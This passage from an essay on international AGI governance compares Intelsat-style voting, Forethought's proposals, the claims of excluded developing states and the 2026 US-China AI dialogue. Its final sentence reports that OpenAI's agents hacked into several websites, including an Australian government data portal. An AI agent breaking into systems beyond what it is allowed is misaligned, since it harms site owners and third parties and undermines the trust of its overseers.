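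One option is to start with the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which together have about 6% of the world's people. Forethought considers them easier partners because AGI would have important military uses and they already trust one another with secrets. A commenter on the online version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* worries that a project with many members could hardly keep the technology from spreading. If so, security concerns will push the founders towards a small membership, whatever they think about representation.

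Forethought leaves the criteria for votes open and does not claim that an international project is desirable. Copying Intelsat's rule of allocating votes by use would still require a definition of use, which could mean the number of people who use the AI, the amount of computing they need or what they pay. Each definition would favour different countries, as Intelsat's treatment of long-distance domestic calls favoured the United States.

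Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a project founded by a small group of democracies, with votes following ownership shares and the United States holding 52%. The plan's two main goals are a monopoly on developing AGI and protection against the leading country becoming a dictatorship. The American majority makes the second goal harder to reach, because the United States could outvote all its partners combined on any question that needs only a simple majority. The protection would therefore have to come from higher voting thresholds and from shared control over the computers and the finished models.

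Development could instead stay with companies that sell shares to people and governments worldwide. Citizens of countries outside the founding group could then become owners, but only if they had money to invest.

### The objection from states left out

A project run by the Five Eyes would make decisions that could affect the other 94% of humanity, who would have no vote on them. Developing countries have objected to this kind of exclusion in the UN's debates on AI. At the vote in February 2026, Uruguay repeated the Group of 77 and China's demand for the "fair inclusion of developing countries" in AI governance. The Group of 77 (2026) also said that the choice of panel members should be transparent and inclusive and reflect regional diversity. These statements were about advisory UN bodies, and the case for inclusion is stronger for an organisation that would build the technology.

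The usual reply is that countries able to build advanced AI will not join on equal terms. Intelsat's history supports this. Within a month of passing its satellite law in August 1962, the American government had decided to keep the UN and developing countries out of the negotiations, because it wanted weighted votes and expected them to insist on one state, one vote. It also feared that the Soviet Union would delay talks at the UN. The American vote against the AI panel is more recent evidence, since a government that objects to a panel of advisers is unlikely to accept one vote among 193 in an organisation that would control its most valuable technology.

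This prediction about bargaining may well be right, but it does not show that the excluded states have no fair claim. Allocating votes by bargaining also favors whoever has something the builders need. In the 1960s, even countries without satellites had some leverage, because an international body with equal votes allocated radio frequencies and the network needed ground stations abroad. For AGI, Forethought finds similar leverage in the chip supply chain, where the Netherlands and Taiwan have companies that nobody can currently replace. Nigeria has about 13 times as many people as the Netherlands but no comparable bargaining power.

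Forethought suggests sharing benefits with non-members so that members do not become overwhelmingly dominant. But without votes, non-members would have to rely on the members' generosity. One compromise would be to divide decisions by subject, as Intelsat did. Investors could decide how to build the system, while an assembly of all states decided how to share the benefits and which uses to prohibit. The investors would have to accept the assembly's decisions on those subjects without having to let it run the project.

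Another way to bring in reluctant partners is to promise them better terms later. Intelsat's European members accepted a weak position in 1964 partly because they expected the American lead in technology to shrink, and by 1973 they had obtained the 40% limit. With AGI, the American lead might grow instead, as Forethought acknowledges, and the United States would then have less reason to give up votes. Partners could protect themselves better by writing the future limit and its date into the first treaty.

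### The dialogue between the United States and China

During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI in which only these two states have a say. They will exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and open a channel for communication about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The two countries have about 21% of the world's people. China has four times the population of the United States, but they have equal power in the dialogue because each can refuse any agreement. Nothing agreed so far binds developers, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers a treaty like those on arms control "very, very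 unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Talks between two governments can move faster than talks among 193, and these two have jurisdiction over the leading AI developers. But AI incidents also affect countries outside the dialogue. For example, OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal.
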